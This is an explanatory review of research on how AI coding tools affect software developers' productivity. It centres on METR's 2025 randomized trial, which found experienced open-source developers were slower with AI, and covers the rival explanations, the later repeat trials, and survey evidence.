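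Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further along the process, to finished software. They matched each of more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. The combined effects of autocomplete and agents shrink at each step towards a release:

| Output | Estimated multiple after adopting all the tools |
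|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

The largest multiples may be too high. For autocomplete alone, the same method gives about 40% more commits, while the randomized experiments gave 14%, with an interval with an upper end of 33%. The populations differ, but people also tend to adopt a tool just before a burst of work, which the researchers tried to correct for by matching on earlier activity. The decline from one row to the next is more convincing than any single row because it compares outcomes for the same developers.

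Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by bottlenecks: people still have to review code and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and zero would mean that the two are needed in fixed proportions. For a single step with equal weights, an assumption made here only for illustration, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

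output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code, H is human effort on the next step, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%, unless people put more effort into the next step or AI takes over some of it.

New software benefits people only once they use it. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in their total use.

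### Why the results are hard to pool

The studies do not measure the same thing, so a larger sample would not reduce this noise as it normally would. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* covers 45 papers that used 187 different markers of productivity and related outcomes, typically about five per paper. Even "task completion time" could mean a stopwatch reading, a rating on a scale or a remark in an interview.

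The choice of measure affects the answer. In the review, 54% of the results tested statistically were positive, compared with 81% of those reported only as a tendency. Some surveys could hardly produce a negative result, because a developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may have slowed down or noticed no change. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey at the bank BNY Mellon in which 86% of engineers were satisfied with Copilot, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week.

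Restricting the pool to randomized trials that count pull requests would not solve the problem, because a pull request is not the same unit of work at every firm. Developers at Accenture averaged one every eight weeks, while those at another firm submit 21 a month. The results also conflict. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a 2025 workplace trial by Jenna Butler and others that found no significant change in merged pull requests.

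### How far the gains separate the two views

Peng's experiment, Google's trial and the first results from the Copilot field experiments came out before *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, so neither view can be credited with predicting them. The later studies also do little to favor one view over the other. On both views, AI tools should be useful to programmers, and even *AI 2027* forecast a research multiplier of only 1.5 for early 2026. A gain of 24% among Microsoft's early adopters, or 1.5x at a firm with unlimited AI budgets, is therefore about equally likely on either view.

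The effect shrinks between code and releases, which fits the slow-diffusion view a little better because that view places the limits downstream of the technology. This is weak evidence, since *AI 2027* also predicts that coding will speed up far more than research, and that later models will take over the steps that still need people. Events at the firm with the doubling target fit either view. Human reviewers became the bottleneck there, and within months the firm had moved much of the reviewing to bots. If the bots catch the mistakes that people used to catch, the firm removed a bottleneck in under a year, but otherwise it has only delayed the work of finding those mistakes.

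## The 2025 trial in which experienced developers were slower

Most of the company studies counted pull requests and found gains. METR's trial in early 2025 timed developers on tasks they had chosen in advance, and AI made them slower. Becker and colleagues, who ran the trial, wanted the tasks to be real work, unlike the web server task in Peng's experiment.

### The developers and their tasks

METR recruited regular contributors to large open-source projects through its own contacts, on Reddit, and among people active on GitHub's most popular projects. Fifty-one developers filled in a first survey, and about 20 had enough experience with their project and enough time to take part. Sixteen remained after some dropped out, two projects paused development, and METR excluded one developer for widespread cheating.

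The 16 developers knew their code very well, having worked on their project for an average of five years and made an average of 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell.

METR paid the developers $150 an hour. It decided against bonuses for finished tasks because bonuses might have led developers to lower their standards or split the work into smaller pieces.

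Where possible, developers split any task that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before a coin flip decided whether they could use it. One task was to fix a sentence-splitting function that treated each exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer forecast an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip ruled out AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

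On tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent that can edit files and run commands. METR gave subscriptions to the 13 who didn't already have one, and trained everyone in a half-hour call. Developers usually used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Of the 16 developers, 93% had used AI chatbots before, but only 44% had used Cursor.

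The developers logged their own working time and usually recorded their screens. They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours each on average. One developer contributed 28 tasks and another only two, so some developers influence the result far more than others.

### Why the estimate uses forecasts

Some tasks took minutes and others took hours, and with only 246 of them, that variation could easily hide the effect of AI. The developers' forecasts help because they account for roughly 35% to 40% of the variation. Their correlation with the actual times was 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it.

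This is why the regression includes the logarithm of the forecast time without AI. If the coefficient on that term, δ, were exactly 1, the regression would simply compare how far the AI-allowed tasks and the other tasks ran past their no-AI forecasts.

The forecasts don't need to be accurate for this to work. Developers made them before the coin flip, so the result could not have influenced them. A developer who expects every task to take half as long as it really does will therefore make the same mistake in both groups.

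The correction has a large effect because developers had expected the AI-allowed tasks to take longer even without AI, an average of 116 minutes compared with 106 for the other tasks. Adjusting for that difference alone would reduce the raw slowdown from 34% to about 22%. The regression also uses logarithms, so a few very long tasks affect it less than they affect an average.

The published result implies that β, the effect of allowing AI on the logarithm of time, is about 0.174, with a standard error of about 0.079. Converting back to percentages gives

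time change = e^0.174 − 1 ≈ +19%

95% interval = e^(0.174 ± 1.96 × 0.079) − 1 ≈ +2% to +39%

### Checks on the result

Becker and colleagues repeated the analysis with different data and assumptions.

| Change to the analysis | Time change |
|---|---|
| None (main estimate) | +19% |
| Divide one average time by the other, with no regression | +34% |
| Leave out 25 early tasks that METR randomized by another method | +20% |
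| Keep only developers who completed all the tasks they had committed to | +21% |
| Keep only developers who completed all such no-AI tasks | +42% |
| Keep only developers with similar code editors in both conditions | +24% |
| Use the length of screen recordings instead of logged time | +25% |
| Make extreme assumptions about review time for tasks that nobody had reviewed yet | +14% or +23% |

Every version of the estimate shows a slowdown. But they all use the same developers and mostly the same tasks, so they test the calculation but not whether other developers would also be slower. When the researchers estimated the effect for each developer separately, three-quarters were slower with AI and a quarter were faster.

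The width of the interval is less certain. Allowing for similarities between tasks by the same developer changes it little, but a bootstrap that resamples developers and then their tasks gives a somewhat wider interval. Since the main interval starts at only +2%, a wider one may well include zero.

The computer scientist Ben Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, argues that the interval means very little. Developers chose the order of their tasks after the coin flip, and order can affect speed. Someone may be faster on their eighth task with a new tool than on their first, or tired by the fourth task in a row. This violates the stable unit treatment value assumption, which requires that a task's outcome depend only on its own assignment. Recht would report only the average and spread of times in each condition. The averages would show the larger slowdown of 34%, so his objection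 is more to the estimate's precision than to its direction.

Becker and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out an effect of task order. If developers did their no-AI tasks first, while they were fresh, the AI tasks would look slower than they should. No developer reported doing this. The researchers did test for early learning, and leaving out up to the first eight of each developer's AI-allowed tasks made little difference. Recht also asked METR to release the data, and it has since done so.

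### Expected, believed and measured speed

Nearly everyone expected AI to help. The table compares average forecasts and beliefs with the measured result.

| Source | Time change | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | −39% | 1.64x |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers, forecast before each task | −24% | 1.32x |
| Developers, estimate after the study | −20% | 1.25x |
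| Measured | +19% | 0.84x |

Few individual forecasters expected AI to slow the developers down. Becker and colleagues report that the machine-learning experts' forecasts ranged from 89% less time to no change. At least one economist expected tasks to take 82% longer, but three-quarters of the economists forecast a time saving of about 26% or more.

The experts overestimated the gain even though they had good information and a modest incentive to be accurate. METR described the design and the projects to them and offered most of them up to $50, depending on how accurate their forecasts were. Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, says in a reply quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that the experts also knew how much experience the developers had with AI tools.

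The developers' own mistake is more surprising because they had just done the work. They had logged their time on every task, but they could not tell from the log how long the same task would have taken in the other condition. In the exit survey, they had to give a single figure for the whole study. To get it right, they would have had to compare two sets of different tasks from memory and allow for how hard each task was.

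The developers did have some sense of which tasks suited AI. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they forecast a time saving of at least a third, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. These subgroups are small, so the pattern is only suggestive. It is consistent with developers ranking their tasks fairly well but expecting too much from AI on almost all of them.

In an essay on how it presented the trial, METR (2025) called developers' overestimate of the speedup a much more robust finding than the slowdown. The measured interval almost touches zero but is far from the 20% time saving that developers believed they had made. METR considered titling its main chart "Developers Overestimate Speedup" and thought this finding more likely to hold in other settings. It kept the slowdown in the title because the effect was real and measured, and because it was somewhat at odds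 with METR's earlier research on the length of tasks that AI can complete, so leaving it out could have looked like hiding an inconvenient result.

There is little direct evidence on how common such large errors are. In its 2026 survey report, METR wrote that it knew of no other study that had both surveyed and experimented on the same people using the same measure. The gap of about 40 percentage points therefore comes from 16 people. Surveys generally report larger gains than experiments, but better AI may explain part of that difference, since most of the relevant surveys date from 2025 or later and most of the experiments from 2024 or earlier.

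The survey gives some reason to distrust its highest answers. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Looking back to March 2025, when the trial was under way, respondents gave a median estimate of a 1.3x gain in value. The trial does not prove that estimate wrong, because it measured time instead of value and its participants were mostly different people.

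### How developers spent their time

To see where the time went, METR had people label 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. METR discarded recordings with cheating, technical faults or a large mismatch with the logged time, which left 84 hours from 74 tasks. The labellers started with the shorter recordings, so long tasks may be underrepresented.

With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, about 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts. The share of idle time, when nothing happened on the screen, was also somewhat higher.

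Reviewing and waiting cannot explain the whole slowdown. If a task takes 119 minutes with AI instead of 100, reviewing and waiting take up 13% of the longer time, or about 15 minutes. That is less than the 19 extra minutes, even if AI saved no coding time. The calculation is rough because the labelled tasks are not the full sample, but it suggests that prompting, idle time or other work also added to the total.

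Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, according to data from the 13 who used METR's subscriptions. Some rejected work had taken a lot of time. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and solved it without AI. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of the AI code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

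### What the result does not show

Becker and colleagues listed conclusions that readers should not draw from the trial. It is not evidence that AI fails to speed up most software developers, since these developers and projects were unusual, or that it fails to help people in other occupations. It also does not show that AI slowed these developers on every task. The researchers say their result is consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also leave open whether much more practice, or better ways of using the same models, would have made people faster.

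The tasks also left out parts of the developers' work, including design discussions and reviews of other people's code, and were shorter than usual. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The participant also left out large, open-ended new work because it was hard to define in advance, though AI might have helped more there. The coin flip makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submitted.

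The result is also limited to AI tools from early 2025. The trial ran from February to June, but developers did most tasks in February and March, before the release of models such as Claude Opus 4. Becker and colleagues wrote that continued progress might soon produce a significant speedup in the same setting. The participant who had held back tasks thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later. In February 2026, METR wrote that AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, though METR had only very weak evidence of how much more.

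## Rival explanations of the 2025 slowdown

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found some evidence for five: developers' excessive optimism about AI, their familiarity with their own code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of knowledge that developers had never written down. They found evidence against six other causes and could not decide about the remaining ten. Much of this evidence comes from interviews or small subsets of the tasks, and the researchers call it speculative.

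The cause matters because it affects what later results we should expect. If weak models caused the slowdown, it should disappear as models improve, but it could last much longer if the cause was unwritten knowledge. Several causes may well have acted together.

### Chance

With only 16 developers, chance could have contributed to the measured slowdown. The estimate is about 2.2 standard errors from zero, so if AI had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Results for individual developers are far noisier. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, the participant reports that his own interval ran from 40% less time with AI to 200% more.

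Chance is a much weaker explanation for the developers' false belief that AI had saved them 20% of their time, because the estimated effect is about five standard errors from that figure.

If chance caused the slowdown, repeating the trial with similar developers and the same tools should give a result closer to zero. METR's repeat trial used newer tools, so it could not test this.

### Too little practice

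Willison thinks that AI tools take much longer to learn than most people expect, and that the trial mainly measured people who were still learning. The trial's results at first seemed to support this explanation, because the only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience had a speedup of roughly 25%. A second developer, whom AI had slowed down, then told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. Adding their tasks brought the estimated speedup for the most experienced users to about zero.

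Many readers saw only the original version. The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter article *Cursor makes developers less effective?* identified the experienced Cursor user as Quentin Anthony, who leads model training at the AI company Zyphra, and credited him with a 38% speedup. But in the Engineering Enablement podcast episode *Unpacking METR's findings*, Anthony says he did not use Cursor. He used a chat program that let him switch between models and control exactly what text each one received.

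Anthony's account still supports a version of the practice explanation. He began using AI heavily around 2021 or 2022, noticed it was slowing him down on some work, and stopped using it there. He now uses it for tests and documentation but not for low-level graphics chip code, which AI companies have little data to train on. Practice seems to have taught him when to use AI more than how to use a particular tool. He accepts that critics who blame the other developers' lack of skill may be right, but says such developers still exist and the useful question is how long they need before AI helps them.

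The trial's data offer little evidence that a short learning curve explains the slowdown. Developers with Cursor experience were slowed about as much as those without it, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Another participant, who maintains the JavaScript project jsdom, found Cursor's agent easy to learn and doubts that inexperience mattered much. None of this rules out a benefit after several hundred hours. If there is one, the same people should get faster with the same models as they practise. Researchers would also have to check that these people had not become slower without AI, since that would make AI look more helpful than it is.

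### Knowledge of the codebase

For the later half of the tasks, developers rated beforehand how familiar each type of task was and how much outside reference material they would need. AI slowed them more on familiar tasks and on tasks they could do largely from memory. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence. One developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes) for the first time thought AI had saved three hours. Another said an agent could not do better than the dedicated maintainer of a specialised part of the code.

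Familiarity could produce this pattern in two ways. The developers may have worked so fast on familiar tasks that AI had little time to save. In that case, experts should keep gaining less than newcomers until AI can complete whole tasks with little supervision. Alternatively, the AI may have lacked facts that the developers knew. One developer knew that a strange-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it, and found such knowledge very hard to pass on to the model. If missing facts were the problem, written explanations should reduce the slowdown even without a better model.

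Unwritten knowledge probably mattered less in some projects than in others. METR later had an AI agent attempt tasks from two of the trial's projects, stdlib and hypothesis. METR judged that the agent had the information it needed, because both projects are well documented and their developers discuss changes in public.

### High standards for finished code

New code in a mature project must work, come with tests and documentation, and follow the project's style. The jsdom maintainer asked Cursor's agent to write a large batch of tests, and neighbouring folders held many examples it could follow. The agent left out links to the bugs that the tests covered, repeated test names, and added too many comments. Few of these faults would have needed fixing in a throwaway project. The work took 4 hours and 20 minutes, against a forecast of one hour, though nobody knows how long it would have taken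 without AI.

If high standards caused the slowdown, they did so mostly before developers submitted their work for review. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes to AI-allowed tasks and 9 minutes on changes to tasks without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Developers might also have used AI to do a more thorough job, in which case some of the extra time improved the work. One admitted making tedious improvements that would not have seemed worthwhile without AI. But developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than those who did not, which is evidence against this explanation, although it depends on their own judgement of what counted as extra work.

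If standards were the main cause of the slowdown, AI should already help the same developers on rough prototypes. The slowdown in mature projects should shrink once agents follow each project's rules without reminders.

### Optimism and over-use

Using AI was optional, so a developer who correctly expected it to waste time on a task could have worked without it and finished in the normal time. Almost any explanation of the slowdown therefore also has to explain why developers kept using AI.

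Anthony compares AI to a button with a 1% chance of fixing everything. Pressing it again is more pleasant than debugging by hand. After 30 minutes of failed prompts, a developer may spend another 30 because starting over would mean accepting that the first 30 were wasted. Anthony advises people to stop if AI has not helped within 10 to 15 minutes.

Developers may also have liked AI for reasons other than speed, since 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. The jsdom maintainer found repetitive work more fun with an agent, though probably no faster. A developer could reasonably accept slower work in return for less effort, but most developers in this trial could not have made this trade knowingly, because they thought they were working faster.

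Optimism explains why people kept using a tool that slowed them down, but not why it slowed them down. If over-use was an important cause, a strict time limit on each attempt with AI should reduce the slowdown, even with the same models.

### Waiting and other work

Waiting for AI took up only about 4% of developers' time, but a short wait can lead to a long distraction. In comments quoted by The Pragmatic Engineer, Anthony says people scroll through social media for 30 minutes when a model needs only 30 seconds. The newsletter's author adds that even useful work during the wait can break a programmer's concentration.

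Distraction may be a bigger problem in ordinary work than it was in the trial. The participant with the wide interval thinks browsing had often cancelled out his gains from AI, but that he was more conscientious during the trial. The jsdom maintainer knew that someone might watch his screen recordings, so he did not switch to other things.

Waiting can also distort the measurement, particularly when developers do other work in the meantime. Suppose two tasks would each take an hour by hand, but a developer running two agents side by side finishes both in 70 minutes. Each task takes 17% longer, yet the developer gets 1.7 times as much done per hour. METR asked developers to log only active time, which reduces this problem, but active time is hard to divide between tasks when someone supervises two agents at once.

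In early 2025, developers rarely worked on other tasks while AI agents ran, so parallel work cannot account for much of the slowdown. It matters more for later trials, in which single tasks could still look slow while total output rises. METR reported in its 2026 update that parallel work had made its newer data harder to interpret.

### Effects of the trial itself

Every participant knew that METR was studying AI, and several said this had led them to use it more than was productive. Developers who described themselves as experimenting with AI, or using it as much as possible, had a larger estimated slowdown than those who used it as they normally would, but the groups were too small for a clear conclusion. Anthony, by contrast, said the trial matched his normal working day.

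Screen recording may have affected tasks done with AI differently from tasks done without it. The jsdom maintainer describes doing his no-AI tasks, which were small jobs in code he knew well, without distractions. If being watched made developers work unusually fast without AI but could not speed up the models, the trial exaggerated the slowdown.

Recruitment may have had a similar effect, because people who depended heavily on AI had a reason not to join a trial that would take it away on half their tasks. Becker and colleagues heard no such concern while recruiting, but one participant said afterwards that they were unlikely to join another trial for this reason.

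If these explanations are right, researchers who recruit heavy AI users, or who measure work unobtrusively through company records, should find a smaller slowdown or a gain, even with the same AI models.

### Why the same models did well on benchmarks

The slowdown was surprising partly because the models seemed capable of much of the work. METR measures this ability with a *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, so it could complete about half of the one-hour tasks in METR's test set by itself. Many tasks in the trial also took people about an hour. Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, looks for the explanation in what the time-horizon tests and the trial each reward.

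The time horizon depends mostly on automatic scoring, in which a program tests the AI's answer and marks it as a pass or a fail. METR's *Research Update* (2025) used both this method and human review on 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, passed the tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts and found none ready to merge.

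Four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests. The core function worked in three of them, but none of the four included adequate tests, and most had problems with documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each attempt that had passed, and an average of 42 minutes per attempt across all 15. The original developers had averaged 78 minutes per task across the 18 tasks.

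In these figures, repairing an attempt takes less time than doing the whole task, but a developer does not know in advance which attempts will succeed. If 38% of attempts save 52 minutes (78 − 26) and the rest save nothing, the average saving is about 20 minutes. If every attempt instead takes the average 42 minutes to repair, the saving is 36 minutes (78 − 42). AI therefore saves time only if prompting, waiting and working out what the agent did take less than about 20 to 36 minutes. This is a rough calculation from METR's subjective repair times, but it shows how a model could do well on a benchmark and still slow a developer down.

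In a larger study, METR (2026) also found a gap between passing tests and being ready to merge. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) without being told whether a human or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. METR therefore scored each model relative to that 68%, so a 34% approval rate counted as 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the automatic tests.

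The human times used for the time horizon may also differ from those in the trial, because METR mostly timed skilled people who were new to the code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a set of notes on METR's time-horizon paper, records that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers on some of METR's internal tasks. At those ratios, an hour of an outsider's work would take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes. However, Claude passed the tests on 38% of tasks that had taken maintainers well over an hour, which is close to what its time horizon would predict without this conversion. The maintainers' advantage may therefore matter less than the contractor comparison suggests when code only has to pass tests, though 18 tasks are too few to be sure.

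### The slow-diffusion reading

On the slow-diffusion view, the trial is an example of a lasting gap between what AI can do and how useful it is. The models could write much of the code, but they could not meet a mature project's other requirements, and developers misjudged when to use them. Becker and colleagues say the slowdown is some evidence that AI is less capable in real use than benchmark scores suggest.

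Later data from companies also fit this reading. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites May 2026 records of 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. Individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster. These records come from a different setting and do not compare randomly chosen groups, so they cannot show that AI caused the extra problems.

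The trial cannot show that the gap is "lasting", because it covered only one spring. METR found that the gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions widened by about 10 percentage points a year, but called this weak evidence. Among models that were the best available when released, the gap grew by only 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. METR also does not claim that the gap shows a fundamental limit. The agents had one attempt at each problem, whereas human developers can revise their work after a reviewer's comments.

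The trial also provides little evidence about the slow-diffusion view's central claim, which concerns human and organisational change. Participants could choose their tools, METR paid for Cursor, and no employer had to approve a purchase or reorganise a department. If AI slowed people down even under these conditions, much of the problem may have been weak AI, and the slow-diffusion view does not depend on AI being weak.

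### The fast-transformation reading

People who hold the fast-transformation view can treat the trial as a measurement of early models that would keep improving. Becker and colleagues provide some support for this reading too. They suggested that a speedup might soon follow, partly because agents could write the core of a solution, an ability they describe as immense progress over one or two years.

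The reasons patches failed in METR's SWE-bench study also changed as models improved. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly rose, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. The gains with Claude 4.5 Sonnet were then mostly in code quality.

Tools improved as well. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a 2026 post, argues that much of the practical progress between April and December 2025 came from the software that lets models act as agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The post says METR now needs test tasks of 16 hours to five days to measure the strongest models. The slow-diffusion view would class better agent software as product innovation, which took months in this case.

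This reading goes beyond the data when it uses the time-horizon curve to predict how useful AI will be at work. The trial measured the effect of AI at only one point in time, so it can't show a trend, and the curve comes mostly from automatically scored tasks. It is fair to doubt that a longer time horizon brings an equal gain in practical speed. But one critic, in an exchange at the AI publication Transformer, dismisses the trend too strongly by arguing that the time-horizon graph should not change anyone's forecast at all.

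Whether developers can train AI on qualities that automatic tests miss is an important open question. METR notes that much recent training rewards models for answers that a program can check. If AI judges can also reliably reward clear code and good documentation, the gap between passing tests and being good enough to merge may close quickly. Otherwise, scores may keep rising faster than usefulness, as the slow-diffusion view implies.

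### Which explanations favour a view

The table gives a judgement of how each explanation, if it turned out to be the main cause, would bear on the two views.

| Main cause | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Neither | There would be no real slowdown to explain |
| Too little practice | Neither | Both views allow for a period of learning |
| Missing knowledge of the codebase | Slow diffusion, slightly | Such knowledge builds up over years and is hard to hand over |
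| High standards for finished code | Neither so far | It depends on whether AI learns to meet them |
| Optimism and over-use | Slow diffusion, slightly | People would need time to learn when AI helps |
| Waiting | Neither | Faster models or parallel agents could help, but people would have to change how they work |
| Effects of the trial | Neither | The slowdown would partly reflect the method |
| Weak early models | Fast transformation, slightly | Progress in AI alone could remove the slowdown |

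A learning curve fits both views because people could take a short or a long time to learn. Slow-diffusion proponents can point out that millions of workers would have to learn new habits and firms would have to give them time. Fast-transformation proponents can reply that better AI will need less skill from its users and AI companies' staff will learn first.

Even the explanations that favour one view do so only slightly. Proponents of fast transformation can accept that AI lacked unwritten knowledge in 2025 if they expect later models to learn on the job. Proponents of slow diffusion can accept that the models were weak, because they never predicted that AI would stop improving. A later speedup for the same developers would therefore be strong evidence against a permanent slowdown, but only weak evidence against slow diffusion.

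## Repeat trials as developers stopped working without AI

If weak models caused the slowdown of early 2025, developers with better models should lose less time or gain some. METR began a second trial in August 2025, as coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading among open-source developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates that developers were somewhat faster with AI this time, but describes those estimates as unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

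### The second trial

Fifty-seven developers took part, with a median of ten years' experience. Ten were from the first trial and 47 were new recruits, who worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The data cover more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR randomized tasks as before, but cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

The time change was −18% for returning developers (−38% to +9%) and −4% for new recruits (−15% to +9%), so neither result differs clearly from zero. The gap between the groups is about one standard error, so chance could explain it. Still, some explanations of the first trial's result, such as developers' familiarity with their code and the strict standards of mature projects, would imply larger gains among the new recruits.

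The change since early 2025 is easier to detect. Dividing the returning developers' time ratio by the ratio from the first trial gives

0.82 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 0.69

Between the two trials, the time developers needed with AI, relative to the time they needed without it, fell by about 31%. A rough 95% interval, treating the trials as independent, is 5% to 50%. The comparison is imperfect because six of the original 16 developers did not return and the tasks differed.

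Results also vary between trials for reasons that a confidence interval doesn't cover. An independent analysis of the first trial assumed that results vary between AI trials about as much as between medical or economic trials. If so, developers in a repeat trial could take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI than without it, even if AI had not improved. That range is probably too wide for a repeat by the same organisation with some of the same people, but such variation is still a reason not to credit the whole change to better AI.

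### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR (2026) found it harder to recruit developers and keep them in the trial because more of them refused to do half their work without AI. The trial therefore lost people who expected the most from AI. Those who joined could still choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% told METR they had held some back to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

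An example shows how this lowers the estimate. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI cuts eight of them to 54 minutes and the other two to 12 minutes.

| Tasks | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Time change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary tasks | 480 | 432 | −10% |
| Two tasks that suit AI very well | 120 | 24 | −80% |
| All ten | 600 | 456 | −24% |

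If the developer withholds the two tasks that suit AI, the trial will show that AI reduces task time by about 10%, although it would reduce the time for the full list by 24%. The coin flip cannot correct this because it applies only to tasks that developers submit. A larger trial would only give a more precise estimate for the wrong set of tasks.

METR's regression makes the difference larger because it averages logarithms of time, which gives more weight to very large percentage savings. The full list would show −33% by that method. A few missing tasks can therefore change the estimate a lot. If one in ten of the new recruits' tasks had been a withheld task that AI cut from 20 hours to two, their average time change would have been about −23% instead of −4%.

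That calculation assumes the developers' expectations were accurate. In the first trial, developers were fairly good at ranking their tasks by how much AI would help, but they overestimated the help on almost all of them. The tasks they withheld from the second trial probably had above-average gains, though perhaps much smaller ones than they expected.

METR believes that these selection effects involved a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. But the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI, who may be the most interesting to study. The problem also gets worse as AI improves, because developers then have more reason to skip the trial or withhold tasks. The true gain could rise steeply while the measured gain hardly moves. A small measured gain in a future trial of this kind would therefore be weak evidence against a large true gain.

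Some developers were also less likely to finish a task after it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If developers abandon the tasks that turn out to be hard, the completed no-AI tasks are unusually easy, and AI looks less useful than it is. The regression cannot adjust for difficulties that developers discovered after making their forecasts.

Some developers also said that the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, depended on whether they had used AI. This could bias the result in either direction, because extra tests take time but may be worth having, while careless code saves time at first but may need fixing later.

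Finally, developers who worked on something else while an agent ran had trouble saying how long each task took, which could make AI look slower or faster than it was. METR considered these problems less serious than the missing developers and tasks.

### Differences between tasks and developers

An independent analyst used METR's published data to estimate which tasks and developers gained most. Across the whole sample, AI reduced the time per task by about 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour and 5% on the others. The analyst chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large difference, so the contrast may be exaggerated.

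The analyst estimated each developer's time saving with a model that pulls noisy individual results towards the group average. The largest estimated saving was 25%, an uplift of about 1.33x, which is well short of the doubling or tripling that some developers report. However, this method can hide a real outlier who completed only a few tasks.

The analyst then roughly adjusted for selection by assuming that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and that these resembled the ones with the largest gains in the data. This raised the overall saving to about 20%, or an uplift of 1.25x. The analyst gave no confidence intervals and deliberately chose assumptions that favoured large gains. Even so, the figure could be too low if the missing tasks include many that AI speeds up tenfold, because the tasks developers agreed to submit would then be a poor guide to the missing ones.

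### What technical workers report

A survey avoids the problem of refusal because nobody has to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median reported gains were 3x in speed and 1.4x to 2x in value.

METR designed two of the value questions to have matching answers. One asked how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The other asked what fraction of last month's value the respondent could have produced without AI. Someone who answered "two months" to the first should have answered "half" to the second. The answers were noticeably inconsistent, so at least some respondents had no stable figure in mind.

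The respondents also thought their gains were growing. Their median estimate of the gain in value was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5x for March 2027.

METR's first trial gives a rough idea of how wrong such reports might be. Its developers overstated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5, reporting 1.25x when the measured figure was 0.84x. If the survey's respondents overstated theirs by the same factor, a reported speed gain of 3x would really be 2x. But there is no particular reason for the error to have stayed the same. People may have become better judges of AI with practice, or worse ones as they lost touch with how long things take by hand.

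METR's other reasons for doubt include the low response rate and the smaller gains its own staff reported. It leans weakly towards thinking its staff were more realistic because they knew about the first trial. But the staff may have overreacted to that result, or their work may suit AI less.

Records of what people do with AI rely less on memory. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff. An AI model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. METR divided that estimate by the time the person had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person.

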